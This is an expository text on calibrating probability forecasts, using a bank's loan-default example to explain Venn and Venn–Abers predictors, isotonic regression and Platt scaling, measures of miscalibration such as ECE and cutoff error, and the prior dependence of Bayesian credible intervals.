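Suppose 3 of a bank's 9 past borrowers defaulted, and the bank records no features. It adds the new applicant to the nine and computes the default rate among the ten for each label the applicant might have. The rate is p₀ = 3/10 if the applicant repays and p₁ = 4/10 if the applicant defaults, and the bank outputs both.

The matching probability is the rate that goes with the applicant's true label, p₀ if the applicant repays and p₁ if the applicant defaults. The bank learns which it was only when the loan ends. The matching probability is exactly calibrated for every distribution, meaning that among applicants for whom it equals p, a fraction p default.

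1. Put all ten cases, with their true labels, in a bag and forget their order. Suppose four of them defaulted.
2. The cases are exchangeable, so each of the ten is equally likely to be the one that came last. The new applicant is therefore a defaulter with probability 4/10.
3. If a defaulter came last, the nine past cases contain 3 defaults. The bank outputs 0.3 and 0.4, and the matching probability is 0.4.
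4. If a repayer came last, the nine past cases contain 4 defaults. The bank outputs 0.4 and 0.5, and the matching probability is again 0.4.

The same holds for a bag with any number m of defaults. The matching probability is m/10 whichever case came last, and the new applicant defaults with probability m/10.

This holds even if the true default rate is only 10%. A matching probability of 0.4 arises either from three defaults among the nine followed by a default, or from four defaults among the nine followed by a repayment. The probabilities of these two cases are 84 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9⁶ and 126 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9⁶, in the ratio 40 to 60. The true rate cancels, so the ratio would be the same for any other rate.

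No single number computed from the nine labels can be exactly calibrated for every distribution, because nine labels do not determine the true rate. The observed rate, here 3/9, meets the weaker condition of overall calibration because it equals the true rate on average.

### Venn predictors

A bank that records features can count defaults among similar applicants. For this it needs a rule that sorts n + 1 labelled cases into groups. The rule may use both the features and the labels, but it must ignore the order of the cases. Any such rule defines a Venn predictor:

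1. Give the new applicant the label 0, sort all n + 1 cases into groups, and let p₀ be the share of defaults in the applicant's group, counting the applicant.
2. Give the new applicant the label 1, sort all the cases again, and let p₁ be the share of defaults in the applicant's group, which may have changed.

The shuffling argument still works because the rule groups the n + 1 cases, with their true labels, the same way whichever case came last. The matching probability is the default rate in the new applicant's group. If several groups share the rate p, a fraction p of all the cases in them default, and every case in those groups is equally likely to be the new one.

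For the bank's model with three scores, the natural rule is to group applicants by score. Among the 1,000 calibration cases, 44 of the 300 with a score of 0.25 defaulted. A new applicant with that score gets p₀ = 44/301 and p₁ = 45/301, or 14.6% and 15.0%.

The matching probability is exactly calibrated for any grouping, but the grouping determines whether the output is useful. If every case has its own group, the new applicant is alone, so p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 1. The matching probability is then the label itself, which is calibrated but gives the bank no information in advance. As with bins, the bank wants groups that differ in risk but are large enough to keep p₀ and p₁ close.

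Vovk and Petej's Theorem 2 shows that Venn predictors are essentially the only way to achieve exact calibration. The theorem covers any method that outputs a set of probabilities, paired with a rule that chooses one of them and may use the true label, provided that neither the method nor the rule depends on the order of the past cases. If the chosen probability is exactly calibrated for every distribution, the set always contains both outputs of some Venn predictor.

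The proof reconstructs the groups:

1. Take a bag of n + 1 labelled cases, let each of them play the new case in turn, and write down the probability that the rule chooses for it.
2. Calibration under every distribution implies calibration within almost every bag. This is because a quantity computed from the bag can average zero under every distribution only if it is itself zero, a property that statisticians call completeness.
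3. Group the cases that received the same probability. The share of defaults in each group equals that probability, so the groups define a Venn predictor.

The theorem fails without the assumption about order. Vovk and Petej give a method that ignores the features, in effect discards the first past case, and applies the simple predictor to the rest. If 3 of 9 borrowers defaulted, it outputs {3/9, 4/9} when the first borrower repaid and {2/9, 3/9} when the first borrower defaulted. One of the two numbers is always exactly calibrated, but no Venn predictor that uses all nine cases has outputs contained in these sets.

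### Isotonic regression

Vovk and Petej's own grouping rule comes from isotonic regression, which Zadrozny and Elkan proposed for recalibration in 2002. Isotonic regression finds the map from scores to probabilities that fits the labels best among all maps that never decrease. Maximising the likelihood and minimising the squared error lead to the same map, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes it:

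1. Sort the cases by score and put each distinct score in its own block, with the block's default rate.
2. If a block has a higher rate than the next block to its right, merge the two and give the merged block its overall default rate.
3. Repeat until the rates never fall from left to right.

Suppose the calibration data are four loans with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and labels 0, 1, 0 and 1. The label falls from 1 at score 0.4 to 0 at score 0.6, so the algorithm merges those two loans into a block with a rate of 1/2. The fitted probabilities are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1.

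Every fitted probability is the default rate in its block, so isotonic regression is a form of binning in which the labels determine the bins. The bank does not have to choose the number of bins, but the binned guarantee does not apply because it requires bins chosen without the labels. In the example, the method gives the highest score a 100% chance of default based on one loan.

### Venn–Abers prediction

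Venn–Abers prediction applies isotonic regression twice, including the new applicant once under each possible label. "Abers" comes from the initials of the statisticians who published the pooling algorithm in 1955.

| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 (new) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels if the applicant repays | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted probabilities | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Labels if the applicant defaults | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
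| Fitted probabilities | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

In both cases, the algorithm merges the three middle loans. They contain one default if the applicant repays and two if the applicant defaults, so p₀ = 1/3 and p₁ = 2/3.

The blocks depend on the scores and labels but not on the order of the cases, so this is a Venn predictor and its matching probability is exactly calibrated. The labels still determine the blocks, but the new case is now used to find them in the same way as the old cases.

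Vovk and Petej's original method is slow because the bank must retrain its model for each new applicant under each possible label. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version that fixes the model in advance and applies isotonic regression to separate calibration data. They prove that the probability matching the applicant's true label is exactly calibrated if the cases are exchangeable.

Vovk and Petej also tried a shortcut that trains the model once and reuses the training cases for calibration, but it can fail badly. Suppose applicants fall into two equally large types with default rates of 1/3 and 2/3, and a model has memorised its training cases. It scores training cases 0 if they are the lower-risk type and 1 if they are the higher-risk type, and it scores anyone new 2. Every new applicant then has the highest score, so p₀ is about 2/3 and p₁ is 1. For a valid Venn predictor, the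 overall default rate must lie between the average p₀ and the average p₁, but here it is 1/2, which is below both.

### One probability from two

A bank that must decide whether to lend usually wants one number. Vovk and Petej derive it from the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. For a forecast p, compare its loss with the loss of the matching probability:

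- If the applicant repays, the extra loss is log(1 − p₀) − log(1 − p).
- If the applicant defaults, the extra loss is log p₁ − log p.

Raising p increases the extra loss in case of repayment and reduces it in case of default, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This gives the merged probability

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

In the example it is (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.5. For squared error, the same reasoning gives m + (p₁ − p₀)(½ − m), where m is the midpoint of p₀ and p₁. The second term moves the result slightly towards 0.5.

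The merged probability is never exactly 0 or 1, so its log loss is always finite. In the example, an applicant with a score of 0.9 would get p₀ = 1/2 and p₁ = 1, which merge to 2/3, whereas plain isotonic regression would give 100%.

### What the interval does not contain

The range from p₀ to p₁ is not guaranteed to contain the applicant's true chance of default, though people often treat it as an interval for that chance. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) incorrectly states that the range "is guaranteed to contain the true probability under standard I.I.D. assumptions".

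A Venn predictor's two probabilities are not guaranteed to bracket the true probability if "true probability" means the individual probability π(X). Barber showed that distribution-free intervals for π(X) must be long when features never repeat and outcomes are hard to predict, but a Venn predictor that ignores the features and has 999 past cases always outputs two probabilities 0.001 apart. Petej and Vovk (2026) describe covering the individual probability as a very different problem from the one they address in *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*.

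The statement is also false if "true probability" means the default rate in the applicant's group. The table shows the predictor that ignores the features, along with the average of its merged probability, when the true rate is 10%.

| Past cases | Distance from p₀ to p₁ | Chance that the interval contains 10% | Average merged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 77% | 17.3% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 26% | 10.8% |
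| 999 | 0.001 | 8% | 10.1% |

The Venn interval misses the true rate more often as the data grow, because its length shrinks like 1/n while the error of an observed rate shrinks only like 1/√n. It shrinks this fast because it measures only how much one more label can change the count. For the bank's middle group, p₀ and p₁ are 14.6% and 15.0%, while the Hoeffding interval for the group's true rate runs from 6.4% to 22.9%. A narrow Venn interval means only that one more label would hardly change the forecast, and the past loans may still give a poor estimate of the true rate.

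The theorem concerns the probability that matches the label, which nobody can identify in advance, because if p₀ and p₁ differ, knowing which one matches means knowing the label. Vovk and Petej offer the intuition that at least one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, but neither is calibrated on its own. In the first row of the table, p₀ averages 9% and p₁ averages 19%, and the calibrated quantity switches between them from one applicant to the next.

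The merged probability has no exact guarantee either, as its average of 17.3% in the first row shows. When the predictor ignores the features, the merged probability equals (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k defaults in n cases. This is Laplace's rule of succession, the Bayesian estimate when all default rates are assumed equally plausible at the start.

Exact calibration is also a marginal property, averaged over calibration sets as well as applicants. With nine past cases and a true default rate of 10%, about 5% of calibration sets contain three or more defaults. A bank that draws one of these will give every applicant a lower probability of at least 0.3 and an upper probability of at least 0.4. More data reduce this problem. Under mild conditions on the data, *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* shows that both isotonic fits become calibrated for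 the bank's own calibration set, with an average squared gap of order n^(−2/3).

### How merged probabilities perform

Since the theorem does not cover merged probabilities, the evidence for using them comes from experiments. Vovk and Petej tested them on nine public datasets with six learning methods. On a dataset of Australian credit applications, Venn–Abers prediction reduced the log loss of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that tends to be overconfident, from 0.839 to 0.355. It barely changed the log loss of logistic regression, from 0.342 to 0.340. Isotonic regression fitted to the training data had an infinite log loss in every experiment, because it gave zero probability to at least one outcome that occurred. Venn–Abers prediction or its invalid shortcut had the lowest log loss on eight of the nine datasets. These two methods did about equally well, so the failure with the memorising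 model may be rare in practice.

Manokhin and Grønhaug ran a larger comparison. Its results do not depend on their description of the interval. They trained 21 kinds of model on 30 datasets with yes-or-no labels. They split each dataset into five parts, tested on each part in turn, and set aside some of the other four for recalibration. The table shows how recalibration changed the log loss on the test data, compared with the same kind of model without it.

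| Method | Average change in log loss | Share of runs with lower log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta scaling | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |

Venn–Abers prediction reduced the Brier score the most on average, by 4.1%, compared with 3.9% for beta scaling and 3.7% for isotonic regression. It rarely made a model much worse. Isotonic regression slightly increased the average log loss. The main drawback of Venn–Abers prediction was that the computing time for making predictions rose by about 140% on average.

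The effect of recalibration varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Recalibration usually helped linear discriminant analysis, an older linear method, but usually harmed CatBoost, a strong method that combines many decision trees. It seldom improved the log loss of the strongest models. Some of the harm may have occurred because the recalibrated models had less training data than the originals. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests, so the small lead of Venn–Abers prediction over beta scaling may be due to chance. A bank with a strong model should compare the recalibrated version with the original on its own held-out loans before adopting it.

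### Labels that are not yes or no

The shuffling argument also works when the label is not 0 or 1. Suppose the bank wants to predict what share of a loan it will lose. If nine past loans in a group have loss shares that sum to 2.7, the group's average with the new loan included will be between 2.7/10 = 27% and 3.7/10 = 37%. The average that includes the new loan's true loss is exactly calibrated.

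van der Laan and Alaa (2024), in *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*, extend Venn–Abers prediction in this way. In principle, their method runs isotonic regression once for every value the new label might take. The lowest and highest values are enough to find the ends of the range. They then add a prediction interval for the label itself:

1. For each candidate label y, run isotonic regression with the new case included.
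2. Compute every case's misfit, the distance between its label and its fitted value.
3. Keep y if its misfit is no larger than the 90% quantile of the misfits in the new case's block.

If the cases are exchangeable, the resulting set contains the true label at least 90% of the time among cases with the same calibrated prediction. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage only on average over all cases. As with Venn–Abers prediction, the calibrated prediction in this guarantee is computed using the true label, so the bank knows it only approximately.

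The later paper on generalised Venn calibration replaces the average in each group with the constant that minimises a chosen loss. Squared error gives the average, and the pinball loss, which penalises overestimates and underestimates at different rates, gives a quantile. Standard conformal prediction is the special case that puts all cases in one group and applies the pinball loss to their nonconformity scores, so its coverage proof uses the same exchangeability argument as the proof for Venn predictors.

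*Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* reports tests of the quantile version on six datasets, with a target coverage of 90%. On data about bicycle rentals, ordinary conformal intervals had an average width of 140. Within groups of cases that had the same calibrated prediction, their miss rate exceeded 10% by an average of 10 percentage points, counting groups with miss rates below 10% as zero. The Venn–Abers intervals had an average width of 100 and an average excess of 1.9 points. But on data about school pupils, both methods had an average width of 780, and ordinary conformal prediction had a slightly smaller excess.

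The same paper introduces a version that corrects average errors within several overlapping groups at once, such as tenants and young applicants. This can take a lot of data. With about 18,000 calibration cases and 9 features, the set of predictions had an average width of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With about 800 cases and 101 features, the average width was 0.67. In the smaller dataset, the prediction computed with the true label had about a quarter of the error of ordinary recalibration, but nobody could have identified that prediction without already knowing the label.

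These extensions work best when the label has known limits, because trying every possible value of an unbounded label would give an infinite range. Petej and Vovk solve this by replacing the new label with the m-th smallest calibration label if it is smaller than that, or with the m-th largest if it is larger than that. With k calibration cases, the label stays unchanged with probability at least 1 − 2m/(k + 1), which is 98% for k = 999 and m = 10. Their interval contains a value that is exactly calibrated for the adjusted label. Each new case takes little computing time because the method only searches a list it has already sorted.

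They then tested single predictions, made by merging the ends of each interval and averaging over ten ways of splitting the training data. Their main experiments used seven standard algorithms on 11 artificial datasets of 10,000 cases. The average error across the algorithms fell on every dataset, but most of the gain came from algorithms that had done poorly. The error of linear regression on linear data rose slightly, from 3.002 to 3.019, and the error of a random forest on one dataset rose from 6.6 to 47.3. With 1,000 cases, the results were mixed when the labels were noisy and worse when they were not. Petej and Vovk write that the improvement is smaller than they had hoped.

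## Which measures of calibration can be verified from data

Binning and Venn prediction replace a model's scores with new probabilities. A bank may instead want to keep its scores and use past loans to check whether they are calibrated. It needs a measure of miscalibration that it can estimate from a finite number of loans, and a small value should mean that it can safely act on the scores. The bank can safely act on scores with a small ECE, but it cannot estimate the ECE from a finite number of loans.

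### A tiny change in the scores can change the ECE a lot

Suppose the label is 1 for 75% of cases, and a model gives every case a forecast of 0.75. The model is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. In an example from *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, the model then moves each forecast by a tiny amount ε, up if the label is going to be 0 and down if it is going to be 1. Every case with a forecast of 0.75 + ε now has the label 0, and every case with a forecast of 0.75 − ε has the label 1, so

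ECE = 0.25 × (0.75 + ε) + 0.75 × (0.25 + ε) = 3/8 + ε.

The ECE jumps from 0 to at least 0.375, however small ε is. If ε is 0.001, rounding the forecasts to two decimal places brings the ECE back to 0.

### Why past loans cannot reveal the ECE

The ECE compares each score with the default rate at exactly that score. If every applicant has a different score, each observed rate comes from one loan, so it is either 0 or 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Comparing each score with its one outcome gives an average gap of about 0.48, whether the bank has a thousand loans or a million.

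A better estimator would not help. Suppose all scores are different but close to 0.5. In the coin-flip world, each applicant's chance of default equals their score, so the average squared gap is 0. In the settled world, advance coin flips have fixed the outcome at each score, so every gap is about 0.5 and the average squared gap is 0.25. The data look the same in both worlds, so any estimate is off by at least 0.125 in one of them. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a general version of this result. If the scores can take every value near some number c, then for any estimator there are distributions under which its average estimate is off by c(1 − c)/2 or nearly so, regardless of the number of cases.

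In practice, analysts group the scores into bins and compare the average score with the default rate in each bin. The answer depends on the number of bins:

- With many bins, chance differences look like miscalibration. For a perfectly calibrated model with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, Chatterjee and Barber calculate that K equal-width bins and n cases give an average squared gap of about K/(6n). With 1,000 cases, this corresponds to a gap of 4 percentage points for 10 bins and 9 points for 50.
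- With few bins, real errors can cancel. One version of their example has scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 and divided into 200 narrow bands. The true rate is alternately 0.2 above the score and 0.2 below it. The ECE is 0.2, but if the bank uses ten equal bins, the errors in each bin cancel and the binned estimate tends to 0 as the data grow.

### Distance from calibration and cutoff error

Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues proposed a more stable measure in 2023. The distance from calibration is the average distance between the scores and the nearest perfectly calibrated forecast:

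dCE(f) = the smallest value of E|g(X) − f(X)| over all perfectly calibrated g.

In the first example, the distance is at most ε, because the constant forecast of 0.75 is calibrated and only ε away.

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* introduces the cutoff calibration error:

Cutoff(f) = the largest value of |E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) ∈ I}]| over all intervals I,

where 1{f(X) ∈ I} is 1 if the score lies in I and 0 otherwise. To calculate it, the bank picks a range of scores, compares the number of defaults that the scores predict with the number that occur, and divides the difference by the total number of applicants. The cutoff error is the largest result for any range. Errors in small groups therefore count for little. If the cutoff error is 0.02, the average gap is at most 4 points in a range that contains half the applicants, but it could be 20 points in a range that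 contains a tenth of them.

The table compares the measures for three forecasts. The second is a bank version of the first example. In it, 20% of applicants default, and the model predicts 0.199 for those who will default and 0.201 for those who will repay.

| Forecast | Distance | Cutoff error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's raw scores | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 0.199 for defaulters, 0.201 for repayers | at most 0.001 | 0.161 | 0.321 |
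| Errors of ±0.2 in alternating bands | at most 0.0015 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

The three measures agree on the raw scores because those scores are all too high, so no errors cancel. In general,

dCE²/9 ≤ Cutoff ≤ ECE, and dCE ≤ ECE.

The cutoff error is at most the ECE because the ECE sums the absolute gaps, so none cancel. For the lower bound, we divide the scores into N bands of equal width and assign everyone in a band that band's true default rate. This forecast is calibrated, and its average distance from the scores is at most N × Cutoff + 1/N. Choosing N close to 1/√Cutoff gives dCE ≤ 3√Cutoff.

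The measures cannot differ as much when a model uses a few well-separated scores. If all the scores are at least b apart, the ECE is at most (1 + 1/b) times the distance. For the bank's three scores, b is 0.2, so the factor is 6.

### Whether a small value protects a decision

The bank lends when the score is below its limit of 20%. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* bounds what a decision maker with such a limit can lose by trusting the scores. In the bank's units, the loss per applicant is at most

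- 5 × ECE, compared with the best possible lending rule based on the scores;
- 10 × Cutoff, compared with the best rule that lends only on one side of a single limit.

A small distance from calibration does not protect the bank in this way. With the second forecast in the table, the bank lends to exactly the 200 applicants in every 1,000 who will default, and loses 800 units. Lending to the other 800 applicants instead would have earned 800 units. The difference is 1.6 units per applicant. Both bounds are close to this, even though the distance from calibration is at most 0.001.

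In the third forecast, all the scores are at least 0.2, so the bank lends to nobody. It could earn about 83 units per 1,000 applicants by lending only in the bands between 0.2 and 0.4 where the true rate is below the score. The cutoff error misses this gain because no single limit picks out those bands. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* treats such rules as an unrealistic standard, because nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

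Bairaktari and colleagues object that considering only single-limit rules weakens the guarantee and overlooks systematic overconfidence. The second objection is overstated, because an overconfident model gives low-risk applicants scores that are too low, and the cutoff error detects this in the range of low scores. It misses only errors that cancel within short ranges.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* proves that when the cutoff error is large, there is some decision for which applying an increasing function to the scores would bring a gain of at least order Cutoff².

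### How many cases an estimate needs

The bank can estimate the cutoff error by applying its definition to past loans that it did not use for training. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* proves that, for every distribution, the estimate is within

(20 + √(2 log(1/δ))) / √n

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 3,000 loans and δ = 0.1, this is 0.40, which is too large to be useful. The constants come from a general argument, and yes-or-no labels allow much better ones. The error of the estimate is at most the sum of two simpler errors, one in the share of applicants who have a score in the range and default, and one in the share who have a score in the range. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of observed cumulative shares, applies to both and gives a total of √(8 log(4/δ)/n). This is 0.10 for 3,000 loans, and 0.05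 takes about 11,800.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* explains more generally which losses a bank can check for. Given a family of adjustments to the scores, each adjustment produces a lending rule when the bank applies its limit to the adjusted scores. Let d be the VC dimension of these rules, which is the largest number of scores they can split into "lend" and "refuse" in every possible way. Estimating the largest possible gain from the adjustments to within ε can be done with roughly d/ε² cases, and every method needs at least about √d.

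The value of d is 1 for increasing adjustments and 2r for rules that refuse applicants in up to r separate ranges of scores. It is infinite for adjustments that change only gradually with the score, because a gradual curve can go slightly above and below the limit at any number of scores. The bank therefore cannot check whether some gradual adjustment would help.

### What a guarantee of low ECE requires

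The earlier impossibility result covered recalibration methods that never merge scores, in the limit of unlimited data. Theorem 4.1 of *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* applies to every method that learns a forecast from data, at every sample size. Suppose a method guarantees, for every distribution, that the ECE is at most c with probability at least 1 − δ. Then for every distribution and every γ between 0 and 1,

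P(S ≤ n²) ≥ 1 − 2e(c + δ + 1/n)/σ².

Here S is the smallest number of different forecasts that covers a share 1 − γ of cases, and e is about 2.718. To find σ², take the share γ of cases whose labels are most predictable and add up their label variances π(X)(1 − π(X)), weighted by how common they are. If every label is a fair coin flip, σ² is 0.25γ. (The paper remarks that it would be at least 0.25, which leaves out the factor γ.)

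The proof again uses a list of people:

1. Draw n² people from the distribution and treat the list as a population. The guarantee must hold there too.
2. If only one person on the list receives a certain forecast, the true rate at that forecast is that person's label. The gap is the distance between the label and the forecast.
3. Whatever the forecast is, this distance is on average at least the variance of the label.
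4. If too many people had a forecast of their own, the ECE on the list would therefore exceed what the guarantee allows.

The variance matters because forecasts can be close to every label when the features nearly determine the outcome. The ECE is then small even if all the forecasts differ, and the theorem gives no limit. When the labels are noisy, the method has to give many people the same forecast.

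With 10,000 loans, the limit of n² values is 100 million, while a binned forecast uses perhaps 20. The theorem therefore mainly rules out smooth forecasts, such as those from logistic regression or Platt scaling, which take infinitely many values. As stated, it excludes them for coin-flip labels only if c + δ is below about 0.046. Using a longer list in the same proof raises that threshold to 0.5.

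### Isotonic regression and Platt scaling

Isotonic regression does have a distribution-free guarantee for the cutoff error. Each fitted probability is the default rate in its block, so predicted and actual defaults match exactly on the calibration data. This does not automatically carry over to new cases, as Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*. But because the fitted map never decreases, any range of new probabilities corresponds to a range of old scores, so the bank only needs the observed shares to be accurate for every range of scores. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cutoff error after isotonic regression is at most

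(30 + 2√(2 log(2/δ))) / √n.

For δ = 0.1, the bound is 34.9/√n. The cutoff error never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only with at least 1,218 loans. Predicting a 50% chance of default for every loan keeps the error at or below 0.5 without any data, and the bound falls below 0.5 only with at least 4,871 loans. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality also improves this bound, to the same √(8 log(4/δ)/n) as before.

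| Calibration loans | Published bound | Bound for yes-or-no labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.64 | 0.099 |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.054 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.035 | 0.005 |

Even the better bound is too loose to guarantee the bank much about its profit. With 3,000 loans, it allows a loss of 10 × 0.099, or about 1 unit per applicant, while the best lending rule in the running example earns 0.62. Binning with ten bins gives a similar tolerance of 0.094 in every bin for the same number of loans. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* proves that, with enough data, isotonic regression and equal-count binning both do about as well as the best increasing map under every proper loss.

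Platt scaling has no such guarantee, because the true rates may not follow the sigmoid curve it fits. For example, suppose a third of applicants score 0.2, a third score 0.5 and a third score 0.8.

| Score | True default rate | Platt scaling with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 64% |

The fitted curve gets the total number of defaults right, but it has to rise between the first two scores, where the true rate is flat. The bank therefore turns down the middle group, although only 10% of them would default.

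*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* proposes a repair in which the bank would estimate the cutoff error of the Platt fit and, if the estimate exceeds a tolerance, report the overall default rate for everyone. The suggested tolerance for n loans is 22.4/√n. The fit in the table has a cutoff error of 0.039, so the bank would need about 330,000 loans to detect it. Switching to isotonic regression instead of the overall rate would preserve the guarantee and give sharper forecasts.

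### Upper bounds on the ECE

The ECE can't be estimated for every distribution, so one option is to add an assumption. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, assume that the true default rate, as a function of the score, has bounded total variation, meaning that its rises and falls add up to at most a known number V. If the rate never falls as the score rises, V = 1 is enough. Their method fits a step function to some of the loans, with a penalty for each rise and fall, and measures the average distance between this function and the scores on the other loans. Adding an allowance for the error of the fit gives an upper bound on the ECE that holds with a chosen probability.

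The bank cannot verify the smoothness assumption from data, so Ciosek and colleagues offer a second method that creates smoothness by adding a little random noise to each score. The noise blurs together the default rates at neighbouring scores. In three classification tasks, noise on a scale of 1/64 barely changed how well the models ranked cases. The bound then applies to the noisy scores, and two identical applicants can receive slightly different scores. The noise can also increase miscalibration. If a calibrated model gives everyone the same score, noise on this scale creates an ECE of about 0.02.

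The amount by which the bound exceeds the true ECE shrinks like n^(−1/4) with the first method and n^(−1/3) with the second, so halving it takes 16 times as much data with the first and 8 times as much with the second. Even the second method needs about 10 million cases to get within 0.01 to 0.02 of the true ECE. In simulations, the usual binned estimate was often as accurate with far less data, but for one of the four default curves its error stayed large no matter how many cases there were.

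### Comparing neighbouring scores

Chatterjee and Barber avoid both bins and noise by using pairs of cases, much as Lee and Barber used pairs of applicants with the same features. They sort the cases by score, multiply the error Y − f(X) of each case by the error of the next one, add up the products and divide by n. Neighbours have almost the same score, so if their true rates are also almost the same, the expected product is close to the squared gap between the score and the true rate. They call the expected value of this estimate rankECE.

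For every distribution, the estimate is within 2.75/√n of rankECE with probability at least 90%. RankECE never exceeds the average squared gap and is at most (V + 1)/n below it, where V is now the total variation of the difference between the true rate and the score. If the true rate never falls as the score rises, V is at most 2, so with 3,000 loans rankECE is at most 0.001 below the average squared gap. In the example with 200 alternating bands, the average squared gap is 0.04. With 10,000 cases, rankECE is at least 0.032, whereas ten equal bins would show no error.

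A small estimate does not prove that the ECE is small, because the true rate could differ sharply between neighbouring scores. But a large estimate is evidence of miscalibration under any distribution, and Chatterjee and Barber use this to test for perfect calibration. With 3,000 scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the test rejects at the 5% level when the estimate exceeds about 0.0055, which corresponds to a gap of 7 percentage points.

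The estimate was also closer to the reference value than binned estimates were for each of four language models that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive. However, the true value is unknown, so the reference was itself a bias-corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

### Protecting every decision

A bank that chooses among many interest rates needs more than a single limit. Bairaktari and colleagues measure its possible loss by swap regret, the most it could gain by consistently replacing some actions with others, such as charging 9% whenever it now charges 7%. The cutoff error bounds swap regret only up to a factor that grows with the number of possible actions.

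They prove that no measure can bound the swap regret of everyone who acts on the exact scores and also approach zero on large samples from a calibrated model. Their solution is to change how the bank uses the scores:

1. Round each score at random up or down to a multiple of 1/m, so that its average stays the same.
2. Calculate a bound on the swap regret that the rounded scores could cause in any decision, ignoring errors of up to 1/m that come from rounding.
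3. Try m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and take the value of m for which the larger of this bound and 1/m is smallest. That larger number is the measure, called the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL).

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a bank that rounds its scores in this way before acting has a swap regret of at most 4 × SCDL. If the SCDL is 0.02, the bank rounds to multiples of 1/64. Its payoffs range from −4 to 1, a width of 5, so its swap regret is at most 4 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.4 units per applicant.

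The table shows how the error of each estimate shrinks with n cases, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Measure | Decisions it protects | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | All | Does not shrink |
| Distance from calibration | None | n^(−1/2) |
| Cutoff error | Those with a single limit | n^(−1/2) |
| ECE of rounded scores | All, if the bank rounds | n^(−1/3) |
| SCDL | All, if the bank rounds | n^(−1/2) |

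No measure that protects every decision can have an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), so the SCDL is close to the best possible. Random rounding can treat identical applicants differently. Always rounding down avoids this and keeps the guarantees, but a tiny change in a score can then change the measure abruptly, as it can with the ECE.

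## Bayesian credible intervals and their dependence on the prior

The guarantees for bins, Venn predictors and calibration measures treat a group's default rate as a fixed unknown number and hold whatever its value. Bayesian statistics instead describes the rate with a probability distribution. Before looking at any loans, the analyst chooses a prior, a distribution that gives the plausibility of each possible rate. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the loan data to give the posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. The analyst can therefore say there is a 95% chance that the rate lies in the range, but that probability depends on the prior as well as on the loans.

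### One bin and two priors

In a bin of i.i.d. cases with default rate θ, the number of defaults among N loans has a binomial distribution. The usual prior for θ is a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1). The probability of seeing k defaults is proportional to θ^k(1 − θ)^(N−k). Multiplying the two gives the posterior, which is Beta(a + k, b + N − k). Its mean is

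(a + k) / (a + b + N),

so the prior works like a + b extra loans, of which a defaulted.

In the bank's middle group, 44 of 300 borrowers defaulted. One analyst uses the flat prior Beta(1, 1), under which all default rates are equally plausible. Another has worked with distressed loans for years, half of which usually default, and uses Beta(50, 50).

| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
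|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 14.9% | 11.1% to 19.1% |
| Beta(50, 50) | 23.5% | 19.5% to 27.8% |

Lending is profitable if the default rate is below 20%. Both analysts apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same 300 loans, but the first recommends lending to the group and the second recommends turning it down.

### Coverage on average and coverage at the true rate

Credible intervals do have a coverage guarantee, but it is an average over the prior. Suppose that θ really comes from the prior, that the number of defaults K then comes from the binomial distribution, and that C(K) is the 1 − α credible interval. By construction, the interval has posterior probability 1 − α for every value of K, so

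P(θ ∈ C(K)) = E[ P(θ ∈ C(K) | K) ] = 1 − α.

The coverage is exact for any number of loans. It would describe a bank with very many bins whose true rates were distributed as the prior assumes.

Suppose a single bin has a fixed rate of 10% and the analyst uses a Beta(50, 50) prior. The table shows how often the 95% credible interval contains 10% over repeated samples of loans, with the flat prior for comparison.

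| Past loans | Average posterior mean, Beta(50, 50) | Coverage, Beta(50, 50) | Coverage, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.4% | 0 | 93% |
| 100 | 30.0% | 0 | 94% |
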